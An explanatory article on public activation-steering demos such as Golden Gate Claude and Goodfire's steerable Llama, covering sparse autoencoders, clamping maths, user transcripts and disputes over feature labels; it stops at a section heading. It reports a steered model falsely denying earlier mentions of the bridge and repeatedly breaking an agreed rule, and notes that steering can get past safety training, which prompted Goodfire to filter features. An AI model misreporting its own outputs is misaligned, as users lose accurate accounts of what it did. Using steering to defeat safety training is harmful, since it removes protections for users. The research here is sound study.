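# Public activation-steering demos and what users did with them

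## What activation steering is and how a demo exposes it

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, without retraining the model or rewording the request. Since 2024, several groups have let the public try it. For 24 hours in May 2024, anyone could talk to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of its Claude chatbot in which researchers had greatly amplified the internal signal for the Golden Gate Bridge. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, offered a chat with a steerable version of Meta's Llama model. The website Neuronpedia has a steering page where visitors choose their own changes, and it also hosts the Assistant Axis, a demo that keeps a model close to its usual assistant persona.

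All of these tools rely on short calculations, which explain much of what can go wrong for users.

### Activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. These lists are the model's activations. A list of three numbers describes an arrow in space, with a length and a direction. A real model's lists are much longer (1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019), but they have a length and a direction in the same sense.

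Steering relies on the idea that some directions in this space correspond to concepts, such as a landmark, a tone of voice, or a bug in a piece of code. A direction that some method has linked to a concept is called a feature. Models seem to use far more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis is that they are nearly at right angles, with small overlaps.

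### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The features in most of these demos come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, the model behind the bridge demo. The SAEs had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

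An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes one value for each feature:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of weights that the SAE has learned for feature i, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and bᵢ is a learned offset. If the sum comes out negative, the value is zero and the feature is off. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation. Each feature has a direction dᵢ of length one, and the decoder adds these directions up in proportion to their values, on top of a constant list b:

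x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the weights so as to make the following quantity small, on average over a great many recorded activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, and λ sets how much it adds. Without this penalty, the SAE could spread each activation over millions of features, and no single feature would mean much. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained with it, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

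The SAE's copy of the activations, x̂, is never exact. The researchers' SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, and the remainder, e = x − x̂, is the error term. The set of features is also incomplete. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, and the researchers thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in the model. If a visitor can't find a feature for "dry humour" in a demo's menu, the SAE may not have learned one.

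### Feature labels

An SAE produces numbered directions, called features, that have no names. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an interactive explainer for Google, describes the separate step that names them. Researchers collect the texts that activate a feature, give them to a language model, and ask what the texts have in common. The answer becomes the feature's label, and a demo's search box searches these labels.

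The label describes what activates the feature, but a person who steers wants to know what the model will do when the feature is forced on. The effect often matches the label. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that activated on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on typos in English prose. When they forced it to three times its highest recorded value on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist, which is roughly what a label like "code error" would suggest.

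A feature's effect when steered can also differ from what activates it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature in Google's Gemma 2 that activates strongly on tokens such as "_primary". Turned up high, it made the model repeat the word "school", as though finishing the phrase "primary school". The same study found that features with a strong measured effect on output steered better and more fluently than features chosen for what activates them. Trying a feature once is not enough to check its label, because a single steering run tests the label at only one setting, as *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) points out. Choosing a feature by its label is therefore a guess, though often a good one.

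### The steering rule

In its simplest form steering is one addition:

x' = x + αv

Activation steering replaces x, the activation for a token at a chosen layer, with x' = x + αv. The steering vector v is a list of numbers of the same length as x, and the steering strength α is a single number that sets how far to move x along v. A negative α moves it in the opposite direction. The rest of the model then runs on x' as usual. The vector can be a feature direction from an SAE, or the average activation over texts that show some trait minus the average over texts that do not.

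Anthropic's researchers used a variant called clamping, which holds a feature at a fixed value whatever the text would have produced:

x' = x + (c − h)d

Here d is the feature's direction, h is the feature's value on this token, and c is the value the person steering wants. The formula follows from writing the activation as the SAE's copy plus an error term. Replacing h with c in the chosen feature's term, and leaving everything else alone, changes the activation by exactly (c − h)d. Keeping the error term matters because the copy misses a good deal. The simpler procedure in the Google explainer replaces the original activation with the altered copy, which loses whatever the SAE failed to capture.

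Plain addition gives every token the same push, while clamping varies the push so that the feature always ends up at the same value. Templeton and colleagues clamped at every token of every input and gave c in multiples of the highest value the feature had reached on the SAE's training data. The bridge feature produced its well-known effect at ten times that maximum. Values inside the normal range typically did little, which they suspected might be because a feature normally activates together with several related ones and they were changing only one. At a hundred times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated endlessly.

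### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, and the activation has only three entries so that readers can check the sums by hand. Let the activation be x = (2, 1, 0) and the feature's direction be d = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The feature's current value is h = 0.5, and a user clamps it to c = 8.

The push is c − h = 7.5. Multiplying d by 7.5 gives (0, 4.5, 6), and adding this to x gives

x' = (2, 5.5, 6).

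The length of x is √(4 + 1 + 0) ≈ 2.24. The length of x' is √(4 + 30.25 + 36) ≈ 8.38, nearly four times as long.

Suppose the first entry, the 2, carried what the user had asked about. Steering did not change it, but transformer layers, the building blocks of these models, rescale each list to a standard size before using it, so only the proportions survive. Scaled to length one, the first entry was 0.89 before steering and is 0.24 after. With a clamp of 80 instead of 8, it would be about 0.02, and almost nothing in the later layers could detect the question, even though it would still be there.

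In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved the general version of this for the usual transformer design. As the strength grows without limit, the model's predictions stop depending on the prompt and depend only on the steering vector. That fits the endless repetition at a hundred times the maximum. The result also helps explain why fluency suffers well before that point, since grammar and the thread of a sentence pass through the same list of numbers as the topic. x' is also unlike the ordinary activations that the later layers were trained on.

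The jump in length also occurs with real activations. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) found that the steering vector often had to be about as long as the activation, or longer. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) partly corrects for this by shrinking the steered activation back to its original length. In the toy case this gives about (0.53, 1.47, 1.60), which has the right length but still points some 60 degrees away from the original activation.

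Steering can do a second kind of damage. Suppose another feature, for an unrelated concept, has the direction (0, 1, 0). Steering raises the activation's value along that direction from 1 to 5.5, because the two directions overlap and a push along one is partly a push along the other. A change in behaviour that the steering was not meant to cause is called an off-target effect, and overlap is one simple way it can happen.

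Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" of steering strength, where the model favours words related to the concept but has not yet collapsed onto a few of them. Its position varies with the prompt, which is a problem for any demo with one fixed setting. They also found, across eleven language models, that steering in either direction made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. The loss was small near zero strength and grew faster than the strength did. Weak steering can do better on a topic the user wants. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) found that a "weddings" vector improved GPT-2-XL's predictions on text about weddings and left its predictions on other text about as good as before.

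### Steering beside prompting and fine-tuning

System prompts and fine-tuning are more familiar ways to change a chatbot. A system prompt is text that the operator attaches to every conversation. Fine-tuning is extra training that alters the model's weights, the stored numbers it uses to turn text into activations. Steering changes neither the text nor the weights. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare the weights to a landscape in which fine-tuning reshapes the land, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path. Steering is also easy to undo, because removing the vector restores the original model. This presumably makes it easier to open a steering tool to the public.

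Prompts also change activations, since the model computes them from everything it reads. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured that change by subtracting the activations a reply produces without an instruction from those the same reply produces with one. When they told a small Llama model to be sycophantic, the instruction changed activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering shifts them equally at every token. This may partly explain why steering often does worse than prompting in measured comparisons. When they let the steering strength vary from token to token, steering did better than the existing methods they tested.

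Anthropic told visitors to its demo that it had made "a precise, surgical change" to Claude's activations, rather than telling the model to play-act as a bridge or retraining it. That is a fair description of the edit, but the overlap in the toy example is a reason to doubt that the edit's effects are equally precise.

Activation steering is older than the public demos. Turner and colleagues trace it to Dathathri and colleagues, who in 2020 used a separate classifier to adjust a model's activations, and to Subramani and colleagues, who in 2022 searched for steering vectors sentence by sentence. In 2023, Turner and colleagues computed a vector by subtracting the activations of one short prompt from those of another, such as "Hate" from "Love". Li and colleagues and Zou and colleagues published related methods the same year.

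### What a demo leaves to its user

Steering a model means choosing the model, the layer, the feature or vector, the strength, the tokens to steer and the prompts. The maker of a public demo always chooses the models on offer and usually the layer, and supplies the SAE and its labels. Demos differ in how many of the other choices they leave to visitors. Anthropic fixed the feature and the strength of its bridge model, and visitors supplied only prompts. On Neuronpedia, according to its guide *Steering*, a visitor picks a model, searches the labels for a feature or takes a preset, sets each feature's strength on a slider that can be positive or negative, and types a message. The default method is the plain addition described above, and the settings include others.

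Who chooses the feature and its strength affects what anyone can learn from a user's success or failure. Anthropic chose both for Golden Gate Claude, so a disappointing session reflects on one feature at one strength. On Neuronpedia, a disappointing session might come from a misleading label, a slider set too high or a feature the SAE never found, and it may be impossible to tell which from the transcript alone. People who talk to a steered model without choosing the feature can find out what steering does to a model, but they learn little about whether steering would get them what they want.

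A person has "control" over a model, as the term is used here, when they get the behaviour they want without changes they did not want. If they ask for cheerfulness, a cheerful reply that gets the date wrong fails this test, and so does an otherwise flawless reply that isn't cheerful. The second condition, avoiding unwanted changes, is close to what Ostermann and colleagues call specificity, meaning that a change to one behaviour has little effect on the rest.

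### Three kinds of record

The evidence on whether demos gave people control in this sense comes in three forms. One is shared transcripts, which are conversations that users chose to publish as screenshots, posts or links, such as those created by Neuronpedia's Share button. They prove that a behaviour occurred at least once, but they are very weak evidence of how often it happens, because people tend to share funny or alarming sessions and not dull ones.

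Usage logs record every session with a tool, including the dull ones, so researchers can count how many visitors tried a negative strength or gave up after one message. Logs don't record what users intended. If somebody sets the slider to its maximum and gets gibberish, the log doesn't show whether they were hoping for a better answer or for gibberish.

A controlled comparison either runs the same prompts with and without steering and scores the results by a rule fixed in advance, or gives participants a set task and compares how they do with different tools. Neuronpedia's page shows the default and steered replies side by side, which gives each visitor a small version of such a comparison, with one prompt and usually one random sample. The page does not include a prompting baseline, in which the same model gets a written instruction to do what the user wants. That comparison matters most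 to someone deciding whether to use steering at all.

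## Golden Gate Claude, May 2024

Golden Gate Claude was a copy of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time, with one feature turned far up. Visitors to Anthropic's chat website, claude.ai, opened it by clicking a small bridge logo.

### The release and its dates

Posts and announcements from that week indicate that the demo ran from 23 May to 24 May 2024. Templeton and colleagues published the paper behind it on Tuesday 21 May, and Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the demo that the paper had come out "on Tuesday", so the demo opened later that week. It was open by the evening of Thursday 23 May (UTC), when a user posted output from the model on X. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote about it on his weblog on 24 May and later added that it had disappeared about 24 hours after release. Anthropic also gave 24 hours in an update to its announcement.

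The paper lists the bridge feature as 34M/31164353, meaning number 31,164,353 in the SAE with roughly 34 million features. That is too many to read through, so Templeton and colleagues gave the model the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and looked at which features activated most strongly on the word "Bridge". Feature 31164353 ranked first, followed by a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. Amplifying any of those other four would presumably have produced a different chatbot, perhaps one that talked about bridges in general.

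The researchers also checked that the feature tracked the bridge itself rather than its English name. They ran the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article through the model in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. In each of them, the feature had the highest average activation of any. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

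The features with directions closest to the bridge feature's included other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, a former military base beside the bridge. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and tourist attractions in other countries further still. Because the directions overlap, steering towards the bridge would also strengthen nearby features, which may be why the demo's replies mentioned fog, sea air and San Francisco sightseeing so often, as well as the bridge.

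### How strongly Anthropic turned the feature up

With the feature set to ten times its recorded maximum, as in the paper, the model identified itself as the bridge. A member of the group chat *Ladies and gentlemen, Golden Gate Claude* copied in Anthropic's account of one such exchange, in which the model was asked about its physical form and replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

Anthropic did not state the feature's strength in its announcement of the public demo. It wrote only that it had turned the strength up, and referred readers to the paper. The demo may have used the same setting as the paper, but the surviving conversations give some reason to doubt it. In a transcript described below, a visitor asked the public version who it was, and the model replied that it was Claude, an AI made by Anthropic, with no physical form and a particular fascination with the Golden Gate Bridge. That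 is a milder effect than the one in the paper. The strength may have been lower, the different question may have changed the reply, or the output may just have varied from one run to the next.

Without that number, anyone who wants to repeat the demo has to search for a workable strength, as the maker of a later Eiffel Tower version did.

### What Anthropic wanted to show

Anthropic said it wanted to let people "see the impact our interpretability work can have". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. The company argued that it had found a feature, changed it and got the result it predicted, which made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how large language models work. It did not offer the demo as a way to get better answers, and a line under each reply warned visitors not to expect "reasonable" responses.

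The argument has some force. Templeton and colleagues chose the label by looking at texts where the feature was active, then tested it by forcing the feature on in conversations where it was otherwise inactive. The model could have produced gibberish or talked about something unrelated, but it talked about the bridge, as expected from the label.

In its announcement, Anthropic called the edit "a precise, surgical change", though users soon found that its effects were less precise. Anthropic also suggested that the same techniques, applied to features for dangerous code, criminal activity or deception, could help make models safer. Templeton and colleagues were more cautious in the paper. They wrote that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly useful, and that they had not rigorously compared their features with other ways of steering. Five months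 later, in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic described the paper's steering experiments as "qualitative" and tested whether steering could reduce social biases.

### What visitors did with it

People used the demo to make jokes, ask what it was, try to make it stop, and do ordinary tasks. These uses overlap, since many of the ordinary requests were presumably also jokes.

Willison, who found the demo "absurdly fun and weird", asked for names for a pet pelican. The model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which it recommended because of the pelican's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". He also asked for a really tasty recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. The reply was formatted like a normal recipe, with a title, ingredient quantities and seven numbered steps. The ingredients included a box of baked Golden Gate Bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater,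 but no pretzels. One step called for a hot air balloon or a helicopter, none used an oven, and the dough consisted of flour, sugar and moisture from the fog.

The recipe shows which abilities steering left intact. The model could still lay out a recipe, keep the steps in order and include the chocolate, but it could no longer write one that a person could cook. Checking only for fluency would have missed this failure.

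Many of the exchanges that other visitors posted in online discussions began with a practical question. One person asked how to change the carburettor in a 1968 Chevelle. The model started with closing the bridge and climbing one of its towers, and ended by recommending a repair shop. Another asked for the capital of Australia and was told San Francisco. A third asked for an easy way to calculate a third of 555 and received advice about driving across the bridge in high wind. One user tried a security company's code-review prompts on the demo, and the model recommended adding fog for privacy.

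Some of the errors had little to do with the bridge. In one reply, Golden Gate Claude wrote that the singer Michael Jackson was born in San Francisco in 1927 to German immigrants and died in 1963. Nothing in the feature's label suggests that it should move a singer's birth by three decades, and a person who wanted only a bridge enthusiast would not have wanted this kind of change.

The effect was also uneven. One person reported that a question about a favourite fable led straight to the bridge, while one about a favourite Bible verse got an ordinary reply that didn't mention it. That person suggested that the steering didn't affect sensitive topics. Someone else then asked how to hotwire a car, and the model refused, as Claude normally would, but offered photographs of the bridge instead. Two or three exchanges are too few to establish a pattern, particularly as the same question might have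 received a different reply on another try.

Anthropic's announcement prompted questions about the model's nature by telling visitors that, if asked what it imagined it looked like, the model would probably describe the bridge. Visitors also commonly tried to make the model stop mentioning the bridge. When one asked for activities that did not involve the bridge, the model suggested walking or cycling across it. Another reported promising the model rewards for leaving the bridge out, threatening punishment for mentioning it, and telling it to check its answer as it went. According to this visitor, the model then gave advice on building a PC with perhaps a single mention of the bridge. When asked for the countries of the European Union, the model listed counties near the bridge, then repeatedly acknowledged the mistake and made it again.

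On 27 May, after the demo had closed, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) collected reactions to it and the paper in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*. He concluded that everyone had a great time, although some people found it a little disturbing to see Claude tied in knots. In the group chat mentioned above, someone quoted Anthropic's line about *beginning* to understand language models and called it terrifying.

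Mowshowitz was more interested in what might come next. He guessed that steering would be extremely useful, and asked where he could find features for brevity and humour, and a sycophancy feature he could turn negative. He also imagined game characters with adjustable personalities. These are requests for control in the sense used here, but users could not try any of them in the demo.

He also reported a disagreement about how to judge the paper. Stephen Casper, who had published a list of predictions about it before it appeared, argued that such work should be judged by its usefulness to engineers, meaning whether it beats the alternatives. Mowshowitz thought this unfair to Anthropic, which had been asking whether the technique worked and what it could do. Both seem right about their own question. Answering Casper's would require comparing steering with prompting, which the demo did not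 do. One visitor noted at the time that a system prompt telling the model to bring everything back to the bridge would have been easier, but guessed that users might have a harder time talking a steered model out of the behavior.

Few records of whole sessions survive. Willison published one complete reply and one line of another. Most of the rest are single replies that people copied or posted as screenshots, often without the earlier turns. Anthropic's announcement gives no count of visitors or sessions. As with other shared transcripts, these fragments can't show how often the model simply answered the question.

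### The forbidden-topic game

*golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024) is one of the few complete conversations. The user riceissa saved the transcript to the code-sharing site GitHub on 24 May. It opens with the model welcoming the visitor to the Golden Gate Bridge and praising the weather.

After asking the model who it was, riceissa asked why it was obsessed with the bridge. The model denied any obsession and said its role was to provide information about notable landmarks. When riceissa asked why, then, it kept mentioning the bridge, the model denied doing so and falsely claimed that its first response, a greeting that named the bridge, had not mentioned it at all. In the same reply, the model correctly said that its first response had described views of the bridge, and it offered to stop mentioning the bridge.

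Then riceissa proposed a game in which the model could not mention San Francisco or the Golden Gate Bridge for its next ten responses. The model broke the rule in the same sentence in which it agreed to play. When riceissa restated the rule, the model broke it again while repeating it back. Asked how it was doing, it described low fog and marine winds without using either name. When then asked "who are you?", it referred to San Francisco landmarks and promised to avoid "the massive bridge this time". riceissa declared that the model had lost.

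They played again. When riceissa asked where it was, the model said it could not discuss this because that would involve the iconic bridge, then gave an orange colour and churning fog as hints that it was nowhere near San Francisco. When riceissa asked why it had brought up San Francisco, it said it had not done so in this round. riceissa tightened the rule so that even a denial would count as a mention. The model agreed and promised to leave out both names. When riceissa asked again where it was, it described the Pacific coast, with the Golden Gate Bridge rising to the west. Told that it had lost again, it said it clearly could not resist mentioning the bridge and might as well embrace it.

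After riceissa proposed the game, ten of the model's eleven replies contained at least one forbidden name. That count is a little harsh, because several of those replies were about the rules, which are hard to discuss without using the names. A fairer count includes only the answers to the four ordinary questions riceissa asked during play (how the model was, who it was, and, twice, where it was). Three of those four answers contained a forbidden name.

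The model evidently took in the instruction, though it did not follow it. It restated the rule correctly more than once and admitted each loss when riceissa pointed it out. So the steering had not made it lose track of the conversation, as steering can at extreme strengths.

The steering rule may explain this. An instruction appears once in the text, and its influence on each new word depends on how later layers use it. If the demo worked as the paper did, clamping pushes the activations towards the bridge at every token, including each one the model has just written. The model loses the game if it slips even once in a reply. Suppose, with an invented figure, that steering leaves a 1% chance at each word that the reply turns to the bridge. A 70-word reply then avoids the bridge about half the time (0.99^70 ≈ 0.49), and three such replies in a row avoid it about one time in eight. Real word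 choices depend on one another, so this is only a rough guide, but even a small push can defeat an instruction that has to hold throughout a reply.

The model's false statements about its own record may have a related cause. If the feature had the same high value on every token, including those in the model's earlier replies, it could not help the model find where it had mentioned the bridge. Other features still could, including the ones for "Golden Gate" and for the names of bridges, which may be why the model could recall some of what it had written. This explanation is a guess from the formula. The model's denial of any obsession also has a simpler possible explanation. Chatbots often disclaim feelings and preferences when asked about them, and an unsteered Claude might have written much the same.

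It is harder to say how much of the losing was due to steering. Nobody ran the same messages through the ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet, and ordinary models can also slip when an instruction names the thing they are supposed to avoid. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so any Claude has a reason to mention the city when asked where it is. The conversation history also made another loss more likely, because language models tend to continue the pattern they are given. By the second round, the conversation was full of bridges and showed the model losing good-naturedly, and its last reply, which began with hearty laughter, continued that pattern.

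A proper test would send the same messages many times to the ordinary model, to the ordinary model with a system prompt about loving the bridge, and to the steered model at several strengths. Counting the forbidden names in the replies would show whether steering resists an instruction better than a prompt does, and from what strength. Outsiders can't run this test on Golden Gate Claude because Anthropic took the demo down and Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary. Still, riceissa's transcript shows that a clear, repeated instruction to drop the subject could fail at the public setting.

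### Whether the label fits the feature

One researcher who had worked with much smaller SAEs objected to calling 34M/31164353 a Golden Gate Bridge feature at all. The researcher accepted that very high activations correspond to the bridge, and that the demo confirmed this, but disputed that the label fits the rest of the feature's activity, most of which is weak.

The evidence came from Anthropic's own test. Templeton and colleagues took roughly a thousand cases in which the feature was active and asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the label fitted each text, from 0 (no connection) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations all scored well. But on the critic's reading of the published chart, the median case scored as irrelevant, so at least half the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. The critic compared the label to calling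 water "the drowning liquid", which describes what water does in extreme cases and would mislead anyone who knew nothing else about it.

The critic also thought the presentation hid the problem. Anthropic named the feature based on its strongest examples and highlighted them. When it showed weaker examples, it sampled evenly across levels of strength, so the few strong activations took up as much of the page as the many weak ones. It also steered the model with the feature set to ten times its maximum, where the label was most likely to be accurate, and not to a tenth of it. The critic asked Anthropic to state what share of all activations each group of examples represented.

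Templeton and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They acknowledged that their features became less specific as activations weakened, and offered several explanations. A weak activation might mean that the model was unsure whether the concept was present, or that the text concerned something related, such as another San Francisco landmark. The SAE might have separated its features imperfectly, or features with overlapping directions might be interfering. Their label for a feature might also be slightly wrong. This did not trouble them much, because they expected very weak activations to mean little and the largest ones to affect behaviour most. They had found that rounding weak activations down to zero could make features more specific without making the SAE's copy of the activations much worse.

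A colleague who had co-written work with the critic made a similar reply in the comments. The colleague agreed that nobody should interpret a feature by its maximum activation alone, but suggested weighting each activation by its strength, arguing that removing small activations damages a model's predictions less than removing large ones. Suppose a feature is active on 100 tokens, with a strength of 10 on ten tokens about the bridge and 0.5 on ninety tokens about other things. By simple count, 10% of the activity concerns the bridge. Weighted by strength, the bridge accounts for 100 out of 145, or about 69%.

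The colleague still thought the weak activations mattered. A feature might blend two things, such as the bridge and positive sentiment. Its label would then be right when the bridge part was strong but wrong when a weak activation came from the sentiment part, and anyone tracing how a model reached an answer would misread those weak activations. However, when Anthropic's researchers forced the code-error feature strongly negative on code that contained a bug, the model predicted the output of working code. The colleague took this as some evidence that the label had captured what the feature did. The critic replied that blends were exactly the worry, and proposed treating features as active only above about half their maximum.

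The same critic also complained that a feature someone cares about may or may not turn up in an SAE, depending on the training run. The critic's evidence was that, of 22 safety-related features the paper listed for its smallest SAE, only 7 seemed to have a counterpart in the list for the largest. A commenter replied that Anthropic's lists were probably not exhaustive, and estimated an 80% chance of finding at least some of the missing features with full access to the data. That is a fair response to the low count, but it answers the broader complaint less well, because finding "at least some" of them could still leave gaps.

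The objection to the label matters little for Golden Gate Claude itself. The demo forced the feature far above its normal range, where the label described its effect, and no user was misled about the topic. The objection matters more to someone who wants a mild effect. Visitors to the demo reported fixations and false facts, so a useful setting for most purposes would presumably be weaker than the one Anthropic chose. A user can't learn much about what the feature does at weaker settings from the top examples behind its label or from a full-strength demo.

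## Goodfire's steerable Llama interface and API, 2024 to 2026

On 25 September 2024, four months after Golden Gate Claude, Goodfire opened a website where visitors could choose features themselves, turn them up or down and see what changed. The site ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chat version of a small open model from Meta, with an SAE that Goodfire had trained for it. Thomas McGrath and three colleagues explained the design in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They wanted people to find out what interpretability techniques "can and cannot do", because they thought the only way to really understand a technology was to use it.

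### A session with the preview

A visitor began by chatting with Llama. The interface then showed the features that contributed most to the reply, and the visitor could change the value of one and get a new reply to compare with the first.

Goodfire chose which features to show through a calculation known as attribution. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and these scores determine what it is likely to write next. Goodfire took one token of the reply and computed

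A = z − z̄

where z is that token's score and z̄ is the average score of all tokens. Subtracting the average keeps out features that raise the scores of nearly all tokens and so do little to favour this one. Goodfire used raw scores because probabilities gave confusing results. A feature can make a token more probable just by lowering the scores of its rivals, and the team wanted to see what had promoted the token itself.

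Goodfire then calculated, for each feature at each position in the conversation, how much A would change if the feature were slightly stronger there. It added up these sensitivities, called gradients, over all the positions for each feature and showed visitors the features with the largest totals.

In an invented example, one feature has gradients of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 on three tokens, and another has 0.5, −0.4 and 0. The totals are 0.6 and 0.1, so the first feature ranks higher, although the second has the largest single gradient. Goodfire tried ranking features by their largest value and found that much less reliable than using totals. That makes sense if a visitor's change applies to every token, because a feature's effects at different positions can then cancel out.

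The list is only a rough guide to what a visitor should change, because it explains one token of the reply and most people want to change the whole reply. Gradients also describe the effect of a tiny change, while the interface allowed large ones.

Visitors could set a feature to any value between −hₘₐₓ and +hₘₐₓ, where hₘₐₓ is the highest value Goodfire had recorded for it in the data used for labelling. An SAE's encoder never produces a negative value, so the lower half of the range doesn't occur in ordinary text. Goodfire included it so that people could block a feature. Suppose the visitor's setting replaces the feature's value, as in clamping, and hₘₐₓ is 8. On a token where the feature's value is 0.5, a setting of 0 moves the activation by 0.5 against the feature's direction, and a setting of −8 moves it by 8.5. On a token where the feature is already off, a setting of 0 does nothing,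 but −8 still moves the activation by 8. Blocking a feature therefore changes the activations much more than switching it off does, even in passages that have nothing to do with the feature.

Goodfire's steering range stopped at a feature's recorded maximum activation, a tenth of the setting that Templeton and colleagues used for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. McGrath and colleagues still reported meaningful changes in Llama, but the models and SAEs differed, so the two scales may not be comparable. Like Anthropic, Goodfire kept the SAE's error term.

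### Chat data and labels

Goodfire recorded the activations for training at layer 19 of Llama's 32 layers while the model processed LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million real conversations between people and chatbots. The team also tried ordinary web text and mixtures of sources, which produced interesting features that were less suitable for changing how a chatbot behaves.

McGrath and colleagues offered two conjectures about why. Chat models read special tokens, hidden from users, that mark things like the start of a turn. The team suspected that many influential features, such as one indicating that the model should reply in a certain style, are active on those tokens, so an SAE trained on web pages would miss them. As for the mixtures, they suspected that a feature becomes understandable earlier in training than it becomes good for steering. When the same amount of data covers more topics, each feature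 gets less training, so a feature could have a sensible label and still steer badly.

Goodfire had Claude write each feature's label from texts across the feature's whole range of activation, not only the strongest examples. This partly addresses the complaint about the Golden Gate Bridge label, which researchers had based on the strongest activations. Goodfire then tested each label by asking a language model to use it to tell a text that activates the feature from one that does not. In a stricter test, the model had to pick the right text out of four, where the other three came from features with similar labels.

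Both tests check whether a label describes what activates a feature, but not what happens when a user turns the feature up. Goodfire knew this and suggested that labelling features by their effect might help, particularly for those active on special tokens or punctuation. Claude tended to label these features as being about the token itself and miss the information they carried about the conversation. According to McGrath and colleagues, many of the most influential features are active on these tokens, so some of the most useful controls in the preview probably had some of the worst labels.

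### What the makers noticed

After trying many interventions, Goodfire reported that some features were easy to steer reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. The team conjectured that a model may spread a concept over several layers. An SAE at layer 19 would then capture only the part of the concept present by that layer, and steering the feature there would change only that part.

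The SAE also contained features the team called "echo" features, which seemed to activate on similar inputs. The sparsity penalty does not prevent them because it is the same for two features at half strength as for one at full strength. With such features, strengthening a behaviour normally required changing only one feature, but preventing a behaviour often required setting several to negative values.

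The proposed explanation for this difference was self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate when something is missing. If so, the model might amplify a strengthened feature and restore a suppressed one. A simpler possibility is that suppressing one of several similar features leaves the others active. Goodfire did not present an experiment to separate these explanations, or say how many features it had tried. These observations come from people who had used the tool a great deal, so they are more informative than a visitor's impression after one session, but they aren't measurements.

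Mowshowitz had hoped for a sycophancy feature that he could turn negative. If Goodfire's observation about suppression holds generally, he might have needed to find several such features, and a visitor who tried only one might wrongly conclude that the model could not be made less sycophantic.

### Features that Goodfire removed

Before the release, Goodfire filtered out many harmful features, along with their sample texts. It also blocked messages to or from the model that violated its rules. The company expected that steering could produce replies that a model's safety training would normally prevent, and it had worked with Haize Labs, a company that tests models for such weaknesses. Safety researchers could request the removed features by email.

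*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) reports that Goodfire removed features from its next two SAEs, about 30% of those for Llama 3.1 8B and about 3.5% of those for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. These percentages include dead features, which never activate, so they don't show how many features Goodfire thought harmful. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes from chats in the training data.

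Filtering adds another reason why a visitor's search might fail, besides gaps in the SAE and poor labels.

### Ember and Auto Steer

On 23 December 2024, Goodfire announced Ember, an API that let developers read or change features of Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Participants in a November hackathon had already used Goodfire's software development kit. Goodfire said its early users included Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer; Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour; and Haize Labs.

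Ember's main addition for steering was Auto Steer. A user typed a short description, such as "be funny", and the tool generated examples that did and did not show that behaviour. It looked for features that distinguished the two sets, chose values for them and returned a list of changes. This saved the user from searching through thousands of labels, but the tool now made most of the choices that visitors to the preview had made themselves, so a disappointing result might mean that it had picked poor features.

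In one published example, Goodfire asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature that made the model talk like a pirate. Claude scored each reply from 0 to 100 on how coherent and pirate-like it was.

Traces of pirate speech first appeared at a strength of 0.4, and the style changed completely at about 0.5. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, but the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1 many facts were wrong, and the model gave some astronomical figures in nautical units such as knots, with much smaller numbers. At 1.4 every factual claim was wrong, but the reply still got a high score because nobody had asked Claude to check the facts.

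By the definition of control used here, a user would have had control only within a narrow range of steering strengths, and could not have told from the score when they had left that range. Goodfire pointed out this problem itself and suggested that a separate accuracy check might solve it. It did not know why steering damaged the model's recall of facts. The example covers one feature and one question, so the width of the range may be quite different for others.

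### Uses that Goodfire proposed

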